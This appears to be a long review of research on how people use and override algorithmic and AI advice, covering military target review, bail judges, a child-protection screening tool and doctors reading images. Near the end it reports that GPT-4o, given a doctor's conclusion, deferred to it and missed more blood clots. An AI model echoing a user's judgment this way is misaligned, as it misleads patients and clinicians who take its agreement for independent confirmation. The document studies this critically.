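Suppose ten reviewers are on duty around the clock and a proper check takes one of them half an hour. Together they can check 480 recommendations a day. If the system produces 1,000 a day, they can check 48% of them (f = 0.48), so even reviewers who catch every error in the recommendations they check will let through 52% of the wrong ones. Reviewers who have time to check everything but catch only half the errors would let through 50%. If the system produces 2,000 a day, the perfect reviewers will let through 76%.

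These figures are invented, since the Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets or for how long. In this example, a reviewer's skepticism or willingness to delegate affects only the recommendations they have time to consider. Reviewers could consider all 1,000 by spending 14 minutes on each, but shorter checks are likely to catch fewer errors. A legal duty to keep a human in charge does not give reviewers more time.

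The calculation depends on what staff do with a recommendation nobody has checked. If they hold it back, a shortage of time leads to fewer strikes rather than more mistaken ones. The Patriot crew could not safely hold back, because the missile they thought they saw would have arrived within about a minute. The building in Minab was not going to move. Commanders may have had military reasons to hit many sites at once, but if CNN's sources are right, their own plan largely set the deadline, and they could have left the building off the first day's list while someone checked it.

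Time pressure can also cause such errors without AI. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed mistakes by overwhelmed personnel. AI can change how many recommendations reach people in the time they have. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up that kind of error if it merely copies existing military tasks.

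Software could also pick out the targets that most need human review. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to check. If 5% of 1,000 targets were flagged, ten reviewers could check all 50 in two and a half hours. This would work only if the flags caught most of the errors and commanders were willing to wait for the results. Commanders in the Minab case already had the warnings, according to CNN.

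## Judges and child-protection screeners using risk scores

Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how often staff rejected a recommended target in Iran, or whether they were right to. Bail judges also decide in minutes, but courts record thousands of similar decisions and what many defendants did afterwards. Researchers can use these records to estimate whether judges made better decisions by overriding the advice.

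Bail and child-protection screening are operational decisions in the management sense, but mistakes can do serious harm. A judge may jail someone who would have caused no trouble or release someone who goes on to hurt another person. A screener may dismiss a call and leave a child in danger, or order an investigation of a family that has done nothing wrong.

### How a bail judge sees a risk score

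*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age, earlier convictions, pending charges and probation status. It produces two totals, one to predict missed court dates and the other to predict new arrests, and converts each into a score from 1 to 6. It recommends detaining defendants with the highest score for new arrests, about 16% of cases, and releasing the rest, often with regular check-ins.

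The judge sees both scores and the recommendation in a report, along with details the algorithm does not use. These include a full description of the charges, whether the defendant is homeless, and any concerns a pretrial services officer noted. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing, which usually lasts less than five minutes.

Judges can override the algorithm's recommendation for any reason. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

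### Comparing judges with the algorithm

When a judge detains someone, nobody learns whether that person would have missed court or committed a crime if released, so researchers cannot simply count the judge's mistakes. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. As D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data come from the same decision system that researchers are trying to improve.

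Judges also differ in how many defendants they release, which affects how much misconduct follows, meaning missed court dates or new arrests before the case ends. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

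This required an estimate of how low-scoring defendants would have behaved if judges had released all of them. Judges in the city work rotating shifts, so which judge a defendant gets is close to random. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for low-scoring defendants against the misconduct rate among those the judge released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. For defendants recommended for release, this gave an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8%. The researchers repeated the calculation with other cut-offs to match the judges' different release rates.

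The data covered 62 judges and 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and about 10% did better. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. The margin of error on both shares is about 12 percentage points, so the judges who did better could be a tiny share of the total or about a fifth.

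Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, but this finding is less certain. The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, and the researchers estimate that it would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of those they detained would have committed misconduct. It would be surprising if judges were detaining the safer defendants, and the margin of error on that 9% is roughly 12 points either way.

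The comparison with the algorithm is better supported. The researchers repeated it more cautiously, extending the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and allowing for the best and worst possible behaviour among the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### What the better judges did differently

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, and for defendants who looked similar in the data it used. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not clearly predict a judge's performance. Police work was the only background factor that did, and former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

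To find out where the difference came from, Angelova and colleagues trained a separate model to imitate each group's decisions using only the algorithm's inputs. The two models performed almost identically, but the better judges outperformed their model and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that the groups differed mainly in how they used private information, which is what a judge knows that the algorithm does not use.

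Weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were more willing to release people whose reports included aggravating factors, such as a perceived threat to others, even though these factors did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

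Weaker judges also reacted more to unrelated cases. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while better judges' rates did not detectably change. Across all judges, the misconduct rate barely changed after such hearings, so the extra detentions did not seem to select riskier people.

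The division into better and weaker judges is rough because the estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify exactly who beat the algorithm. The researchers put a judge in the better group if the probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. On average, the better group reduced misconduct by 1.5 points compared with the algorithm, and the weaker group increased it by 3.5 points.

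Judges' performance in the first half of their cases correlated with their performance in the second half at 0.64, after adjustment for noise. This is stronger evidence of a stable personal difference than the studies of executives and consultants provide. But the judges differed in skill rather than in how readily they followed advice, so sorting people into types by how often they override would have missed this difference.

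Judges' circumstances can affect how readily they follow advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before a competitive partisan election. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct rates changed little.

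A recommendation can also affect judges without giving them new information about the defendant. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which bail judges did and did not receive explicit recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge may find it easier to defend releasing someone who later commits a crime if the algorithm recommended release.

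### Randomized trials of a pretrial score

All the judges in Angelova and colleagues' main study saw the scores, so the study cannot show whether seeing them improved decisions. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested this by randomly choosing the cases in which the judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions use. The PSA scores the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime, based on the defendant's age and criminal history. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release without a deposit.

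Random assignment gets around the missing outcomes. Suppose that a decision is wrong if the judge releases someone who then offends, or requires cash bail from someone who would not have offended. Let K be the unknown number of people in a group who would offend if released without bail. The number of wrong decisions is then:

errors = 2 × (offences among people released without bail) + (people given cash bail) − K

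The offences count twice because each one is an error and also means that one fewer of the K people was given bail. Random assignment makes K about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when researchers compare them. For example, if judges without the score release 750 of 1,000 people and 150 offend, they make 550 − K errors. If judges with the score release 740 of 1,000 and 145 offend, they also make 550 − K errors, so the score has not helped.

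*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to interim data on 1,891 cases from Dane County. Seeing the PSA raised judges' agreement with its recommendations from 69.9% to 75.5% but did not significantly improve the accuracy of their decisions. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on decisions, although the PSA appeared to widen an existing gender gap in judges' decisions, to the disadvantage of men.

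Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that always following the PSA would have led to more errors than the judges made, at least for missed court dates and violent crime. Angelova and colleagues found that most judges do worse than an algorithm, but they matched the algorithm to each judge's release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the PSA at its own, harsher rate. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges without it required bail in 25%. A score can rank defendants by risk better than a judge does and still lead to more errors if the local formula recommends bail too readily.

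The same research group ran a similar trial in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges there were usually harsher than the PSA recommended, while Dane County judges were usually more lenient.

| Share of all cases | Judge harsher than the PSA | Judge more lenient than the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, PSA not shown | 9.4% | 20.7% |
| Dane County, PSA shown | 7.4% | 17.1% |
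| Utah, PSA not shown | 52.7% | 5.0% |
| Utah, PSA shown | 46.1% | 5.6% |

The PSA calculates its scores the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction sets its own formula for turning them into recommendations. Court procedures differ too, and Utah's judges made this first decision from files, without a hearing. High rates of disagreement may therefore reflect local rules and practice more than judges' attitudes to algorithms. In both places, showing judges the PSA brought their decisions somewhat closer to the recommendations.

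### When the Allegheny County score was wrong

The scores in the bail studies were working as designed. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault let researchers see what people did when a score was wrong.

Call workers at Allegheny County's child-protection hotline decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them. For each child, the tool uses public records, including welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health data, to predict whether the child will be removed from home and whether the hotline will receive another call about the child. It converts each prediction into a score from 1 to 20, and the call worker sees the highest score for any child in the case.

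If any child scores 18 or more for risk of removal from the home, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". Call workers can still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

After the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some inputs, often recording zero when the correct value was higher. Most scores were still correct or nearly correct, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that call workers should have seen. If staff had followed the tool blindly, cases with the same displayed score would have been equally likely to be investigated, whether or not the score was correct.

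Staff did not follow the displayed scores blindly. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed, compared with about 30% of the others. Cases that should have been mandatory screen-ins were about as likely to be investigated when the displayed score was much too low as when it was not.

Call workers were less consistent at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of those that it labelled mandatory by mistake. Some of the mislabelled cases may still have warranted investigation because of the call itself.

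The staff may not have realised that the scores were wrong. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and they could still see the correct information in the underlying records. A call worker who formed an independent view from those records could correct an error without noticing it. But the staff had not simply ignored the tool, since the investigation rate for cases that qualified as mandatory under the corrected scores rose from 58% to 71% after it was introduced.

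The fault was not a randomized experiment, and the recalculated scores were not a perfect benchmark. Some records had changed since the original call, for example when the county had identified a different person as the suspected abuser. Changes that resulted from an investigation could make staff look better at spotting underestimated risk than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the record changes affected the scores much less than the fault did.

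### Services for children and racial disparities

The results of the investigations support the call workers' judgment. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose scores had been underestimated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. Across all investigations, the share that led to services rose from 18% before the tool to 21% afterwards, and the share connected to a case that was already open rose from 19% to 23%. The share of calls investigated stayed at around 45%, so staff seem to have chosen cases somewhat better. But the agency decides which families receive services, and these figures do not show whether fewer children came to harm.

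De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that the tool worsened racial disparities. After its introduction, investigation rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among cases that qualified as mandatory under the corrected scores, rates rose for both groups, and slightly more for white children.

*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes research with a different result in Kentucky, where judges using a pretrial score ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. The score was meant to support bail reform, but racial disparities in release grew and the overall number of releases did not increase. Overriding a score can therefore reduce or increase unfairness, depending on when people do it.

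### What makes an override useful

Evidence from judges and call workers suggests that people can override more bad recommendations than good ones when they know a relevant fact that the score leaves out or can see that the score is based on faulty data. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives both as reasons to let judges depart from an algorithm's recommendation.

Suppose a defendant has a high score partly because of three missed court dates. A judge who learns that addiction caused the absences, and that the defendant has since started treatment, knows something relevant that the score leaves out. A judge who notices that the missed dates belong to someone else with the same name has found an error in the data. But a judge who distrusts the defendant for having no telephone number is using private information that adds little except noise.

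Finding faulty data also depends on access to the original records. Allegheny's call workers had that access and had also worked without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether staff who start after a tool is introduced would do as well. They also suggest that showing the inputs next to the score might have helped staff notice the fault, or might have discouraged them from checking the original records.

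### Aims other than predicted risk

The bail studies mostly count a departure from the score as an error if it makes predictions of misconduct less accurate. But judges may have legitimate reasons to depart from a score even when its prediction is right.

Virginia's courts introduced risk scores in the early 2000s to help judges keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just above and just below the cut-off for a low-risk recommendation. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet fewer than half of all defendants with a low-risk recommendation avoided jail or prison. Overall, the study found no reduction in imprisonment and no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

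Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who tend to score high because young people reoffend more often. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. After Virginia introduced the scores, young defendants' chance of imprisonment rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. In the published version (2024), they conclude that strict adherence would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for young people.

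A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence may agree that the risk of reoffending is high but consider the defendant less culpable, so the shorter sentence is not necessarily a prediction error. The Virginia score also predicted reoffending only weakly. According to Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023), a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not about 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

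Other aims do not justify every departure. The appendix also reports that Black defendants received sentences about 13% longer than those of other defendants with the same risk score, after adjustment for the recommended sentence, the judge and other factors. Differences between cases that are missing from the data may explain part of this gap, but race is not a legitimate reason for a longer sentence.

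Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a reluctance to jail young people affects bail decisions too. If so, earlier research overstated judges' prediction errors. Angelova and colleagues have a reasonable reply for the city they studied. The law there allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and most judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers analyzed younger and older defendants separately. Weighting each type of misconduct by its cost to society also made little difference, with 91% of judges doing worse. By that city's legal standard for bail, most judges' overrides therefore seem to have made decisions worse. The same test would be unfair at sentencing, where the law allows judges to pursue several aims.

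*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes rulings by the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin that accepted risk scores in sentencing as long as judges kept discretion over how to use them. That discretion lets a judge consider the individual defendant, but the bail evidence shows that it does not guarantee more accurate predictions.

Even people who agree that only misconduct and detention matter may disagree about how to weigh them. Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%. Out of every 100 defendants, judges released 83, of whom about 13 committed misconduct. Releasing all 100 would free 17 more people, but about 15 in total would commit misconduct. Judges cannot tell from the risk scores whether freeing those 17 people is worth the additional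 misconduct.

Imai and colleagues add that a risk score predicts what will happen if the judge releases someone, but not how bail would change the outcome. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of arrest for a new crime if released without bail. Cash bail would reduce the first defendant's chance to 10% but leave the second's at 30%. They have the same risk score, but the case for requiring bail is much stronger for the first.

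Imai and colleagues reanalysed the Utah trial under different assumptions about how harmful crime, cash bail and unnecessary detention are, and found that whether judges did better with the PSA depended on those assumptions. The more harmful they assumed cash bail to be, the more the results favoured showing judges the PSA, because judges who saw it required bail less often.

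## Doctors reading images and making diagnoses

Doctors' decisions are easier to check than decisions to jail defendants, because nobody can learn how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Researchers can take an old X-ray or tissue sample, obtain the best available diagnosis, and compare it with doctors' readings made with and without AI. Such experiments have found doctors relying on AI both too much and too little, sometimes in the same study.

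### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Pathologists examine tissue, and they routinely estimate what percentage of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. Genetic tests on a tumour need a minimum percentage to work. If the estimate is too high, the laboratory may test a sample with too few tumour cells and miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting the cells takes too long, so pathologists estimate by eye, and their estimates often differ widely.

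Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 experts, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage in 20 images. After a two-week break, the experts judged the same images again with an AI system's estimate. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half the images had a ten-second time limit.

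With AI, the experts' average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. To measure overreliance, the researchers checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common genetic test. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been on the correct side without AI moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In 29 others, an expert corrected a mistake after seeing correct AI advice.

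So the AI made estimates more accurate on average, but it moved slightly more of them to the wrong side of the threshold than to the right side. Suppose the true figure is 45% and an expert changes an estimate from 60% to 50%. The error shrinks by ten points, but the laboratory would run the test either way. If the true figure is 26% and the expert goes from 27% to 23%, the error grows by only two points, but the sample now appears unsuitable for the test.

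The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so experts must have followed more than 7% of the wrong advice. But no one repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes may have happened only because people don't always judge the same image the same way twice.

Time pressure did not make these harmful changes more common, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. The average error in these cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases this difference could be chance. There is better evidence that the experts relied on the AI more when hurried. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's figure) to 1 (adopting it), their reliance averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it.

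Moving about halfway towards the AI's estimate may be reasonable, because the average of two equally good, independent estimates is usually better than either one. The experts also moved towards the AI's poor estimates, but not as far.

Experts with more experience relied on the AI less. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience, from under five years to over 15. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less, but those who were more confident while using it relied on it more, perhaps because adopting its estimate made them feel surer.

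The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong advice also misled experienced radiologists less often than inexperienced ones. The 27 radiologists saw ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

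In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 medical providers had limited time to decide whether simulated trauma patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They were more likely to decide correctly with an AI's summary and recommendation than without AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. They disagreed sharply about the recommendations, which some used to check their own decisions and others thought lacked nuance and could bias a doctor.

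### Physicians given wrong advice by a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations, and the rest received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

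Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much worse physicians did with flawed advice than they would have done alone. Part of the gap may be due to good advice helping the other group. The trial does show that physicians relied too much on the model even though they had taken a substantial course on AI and were free to ignore its advice.

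In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, researchers gave 72 physicians with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

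Unlike a general warning, the traffic light gave physicians information about the individual case, which they need in order to follow AI advice selectively. But the researchers had planted the errors, and planted errors may be easy for other models to detect. When a model makes an unplanted mistake, the light may still be green because the other models make the same mistake.

Showing physicians the reasons for a recommendation has been less successful. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also reports that physicians often kept their answers or gave worse ones after a biased response from a model, and that seeing the model's reasoning did not help.

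### Citations and natural errors

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that a model made on its own. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and judged whether the cited sources supported that answer. After that, they could change their own answer.

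Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Whether they accepted CORA's advice depended heavily on how they judged its sources:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

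Checking the sources was sensible, because CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found a supporting source, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, checking led physicians to give up a right one. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it.

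Underreliance was more common than overreliance. The physicians kept a wrong answer 61 times when CORA was right, and gave up a right answer 17 times when CORA was wrong. The published counts imply that CORA was right about 87.5% of the time. The physicians would have been more accurate if they had always followed it, but they would also have repeated all its mistakes.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave physicians either access to GPT-4 or only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* reports that physicians in a 2026 trial did improve with AI, whether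 it gave the first or the second opinion, but physicians and AI together were not clearly better than the AI alone.

### Why radiologists gained little from accurate predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) investigated why good advice might fail to help. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients and estimated the probability of various abnormalities. They saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged accuracy by comparing the participants' estimates with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

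The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their error by 4%.

The average hid gains and losses that cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped when radiologists were unsure, and did harm when radiologists were already confident, and usually right, that nothing was wrong.

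Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. To measure them, they work with odds, the chance that an abnormality is present divided by the chance that it is absent. An ideal reasoner would multiply their own odds by the strength of the AI's new evidence. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying becomes adding, and the researchers estimate that radiologists combined the two roughly like this:

final log-odds = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × log of the AI's evidence

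An ideal reasoner would give both a weight of 1, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI provides new evidence that should multiply those odds by four, raising the chance to 50%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist ends up at only about 30%.

Underweighting the AI's prediction would reduce the benefit of good advice but would not by itself make decisions worse, because the radiologist would still move in the right direction. The harm comes from the second mistake, treating the prediction as independent of the radiologist's own reading. Both are based on the same X-ray, so the prediction partly reflects evidence the radiologist has already used.

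In an invented example, an abnormality occurs in 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and puts the chance at 50%. The AI gives 30%. That is above the usual 10%, so it looks like further evidence of an abnormality, and with the estimated weights the radiologist raises the 50% to about 59%. But if the AI normally gives 60% when a radiologist sees a shadow like this, 30% is unusually low, and the radiologist should have lowered the 50%.

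When the AI put the chance between 20% and 60%, radiologists in the experiment raised their estimates on average, although an ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

The explanation is less certain than the finding that the AI's predictions did not help on average. The researchers did not register this part of the analysis in advance, and other models of how radiologists reason might fit the data equally well. The AI was an older image classifier that gave probabilities without written reasons, so doctors may respond differently to a language model that explains its answers.

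### Assigning cases to the doctor or the AI

If radiologists are bad at combining their own judgement with the AI's prediction, it may be better to keep the two separate. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide at each level of the AI's prediction, allowing for the cost of radiologists' time. They found that either the radiologist or the AI should decide alone for most patients, and that few cases should go to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction.

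The following invented figures show how this could work. The AI is confident in 60 of 100 cases and uncertain in 40.

| Who decides | Accuracy in the 60 confident cases | Accuracy in the 40 uncertain cases | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 90% | 78% | 85.2% |
| AI alone | 97% | 65% | 84.2% |
| Radiologist with AI in every case | 92% | 75% | 85.2% |
| AI in confident cases, radiologist alone in the rest | 97% | 78% | 89.4% |

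When the radiologist uses the AI in every case, its help with the confident cases exactly offsets its harm in the uncertain ones. Dividing the cases between the radiologist and the AI gives each kind of case to the stronger reader and leaves the radiologist with 60 fewer to read.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this idea in a different field and found a similar result. Online participants judged whether statements were true or false. The most accurate arrangement let the AI decide when it was confident and passed the other statements to people along with its prediction. Leaving out the prediction made almost no difference. Participants underused the AI mainly because they were too confident in their own judgment, not because they underestimated the AI, so telling people how good a system is may not be enough.

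Nobody has shown that dividing cases this way works as well in a hospital as it does in the calculation, which assumes that the AI's confidence remains a good guide to its accuracy. A new type of scanner or patient could make the AI confidently wrong, and no doctor would be reading those cases to override it. A hospital could have radiologists read a random sample of them, which would reveal a widespread fault but miss most individual mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues find that many more patients should go to a radiologist who uses AI if radiologists learn to combine the information correctly.

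### Which radiologists benefit

On average, 48% of the radiologists in the experiment improved with AI. A further analysis of the data found real differences in how AI affected them. The 48% figure alone does not show this, because about half would appear to improve by chance if AI had no real effect on anyone. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* quotes one of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, as saying that AI helps some radiologists and hurts others.

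Agarwal and colleagues report that neither radiologists' experience nor their accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would benefit from it, so giving AI only to junior or weaker radiologists would not reliably select those it helps. They cite a 2026 study by Martin in which radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more from AI. Caplin and colleagues similarly found that well-calibrated workers make better use of it.

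Experience did predict how much pathologists relied on AI and how well radiologists resisted wrong advice about mammograms. The results are compatible because an experienced doctor may reject more wrong advice but also more right advice, and end up with the same accuracy.

### The role given to the model

All these studies measure how doctors respond to advice. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) show that the advice itself can change with the role people give the model. They reviewed 113 papers on decision-making with language models and identified 17 roles, such as giving a second opinion, judging another system's output, arguing the opposite case or explaining a prediction. They call these roles archetypes, meaning the model's job rather than a type of user.

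The researchers tested some of the roles by giving GPT-4o the same 100 radiology reports from patients with suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Half of the patients had a clot. The researchers left out reports that mentioned embolism by name, because those were too easy.

As a judge, GPT-4o learned what another AI model had predicted and assessed whether it was accurate. As a second opinion, it learned what a doctor had concluded and gave its own view. The researchers varied whether that earlier conclusion was positive or negative. The counts below follow from the accuracy figures they report:

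| Role of GPT-4o | Earlier conclusion | Clots found, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge of an AI model | No clot | 44 | 7 |
| Judge of an AI model | Clot | 47 | 2 |
| Second opinion for a doctor | No clot | 40 | 0 |
| Second opinion for a doctor | Clot | 45 | 1 |

When the earlier conclusion was "no clot", GPT-4o missed six clots and raised seven false alarms as a judge, but missed ten clots and raised no false alarms as a second opinion. Its verdict differed between the two roles on 11 of the 100 reports, and in all 11 it said "no clot" as the second opinion. A difference this one-sided is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001).

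The two roles differ in both the task and the source of the earlier conclusion, so the test cannot show whether GPT-4o was deferring to doctors or responding to how the question was posed. The test also covers only one model and one set of prompts. But within the second-opinion role, only the doctor's conclusion changed, and GPT-4o missed ten clots when the doctor had found none, compared with five when the doctor had found a clot.

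This makes the model's agreement less reassuring than it seems. If a doctor misses a clot and tells the model there isn't one, the model is more likely to miss it too. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) raises the same concern about longer conversations, in which a model may repeat a clinician's earlier diagnosis as if it had reached it independently. Radiologists already tend to treat the AI's reading as independent of their own, even when both are based on the same X-ray. The two readings are even less independent if the AI has also been given the radiologist's answer.

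One remedy is to ask the model for its diagnosis before telling it the doctor's. This removes the doctor's influence on the model, but the doctor still needs to reach a conclusion before seeing the model's answer, or that answer will influence the doctor.

### Skill without the AI

Overriding wrong advice takes skill, and doctors may lose some of that skill if they routinely use AI. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help detect growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

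A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients, but the study was observational. The patients or the doctors' workload may have changed during the study, and doctors may have chosen to use AI for different patients. The result also may not apply to diagnosis from a written case, which may depend less on constant attention than spotting growths on a screen does.

Trainees face a different risk, because they may never acquire the skill. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who use a model to get answers may not learn to generate possible diagnoses and revise them as new information arrives, but much of the support for this warning comes from opinion pieces and surveys. The consultants who handed their whole case to GPT-4 also seemed to learn little, though no one tested their skills.

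How an AI presents its help may affect how much people learn from it. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment in which members of the public made decisions about nutrition. Those who saw only the AI's explanations and had to draw their own conclusions learned more than those without AI. Those who received a recommendation after deciding showed no measurable learning.

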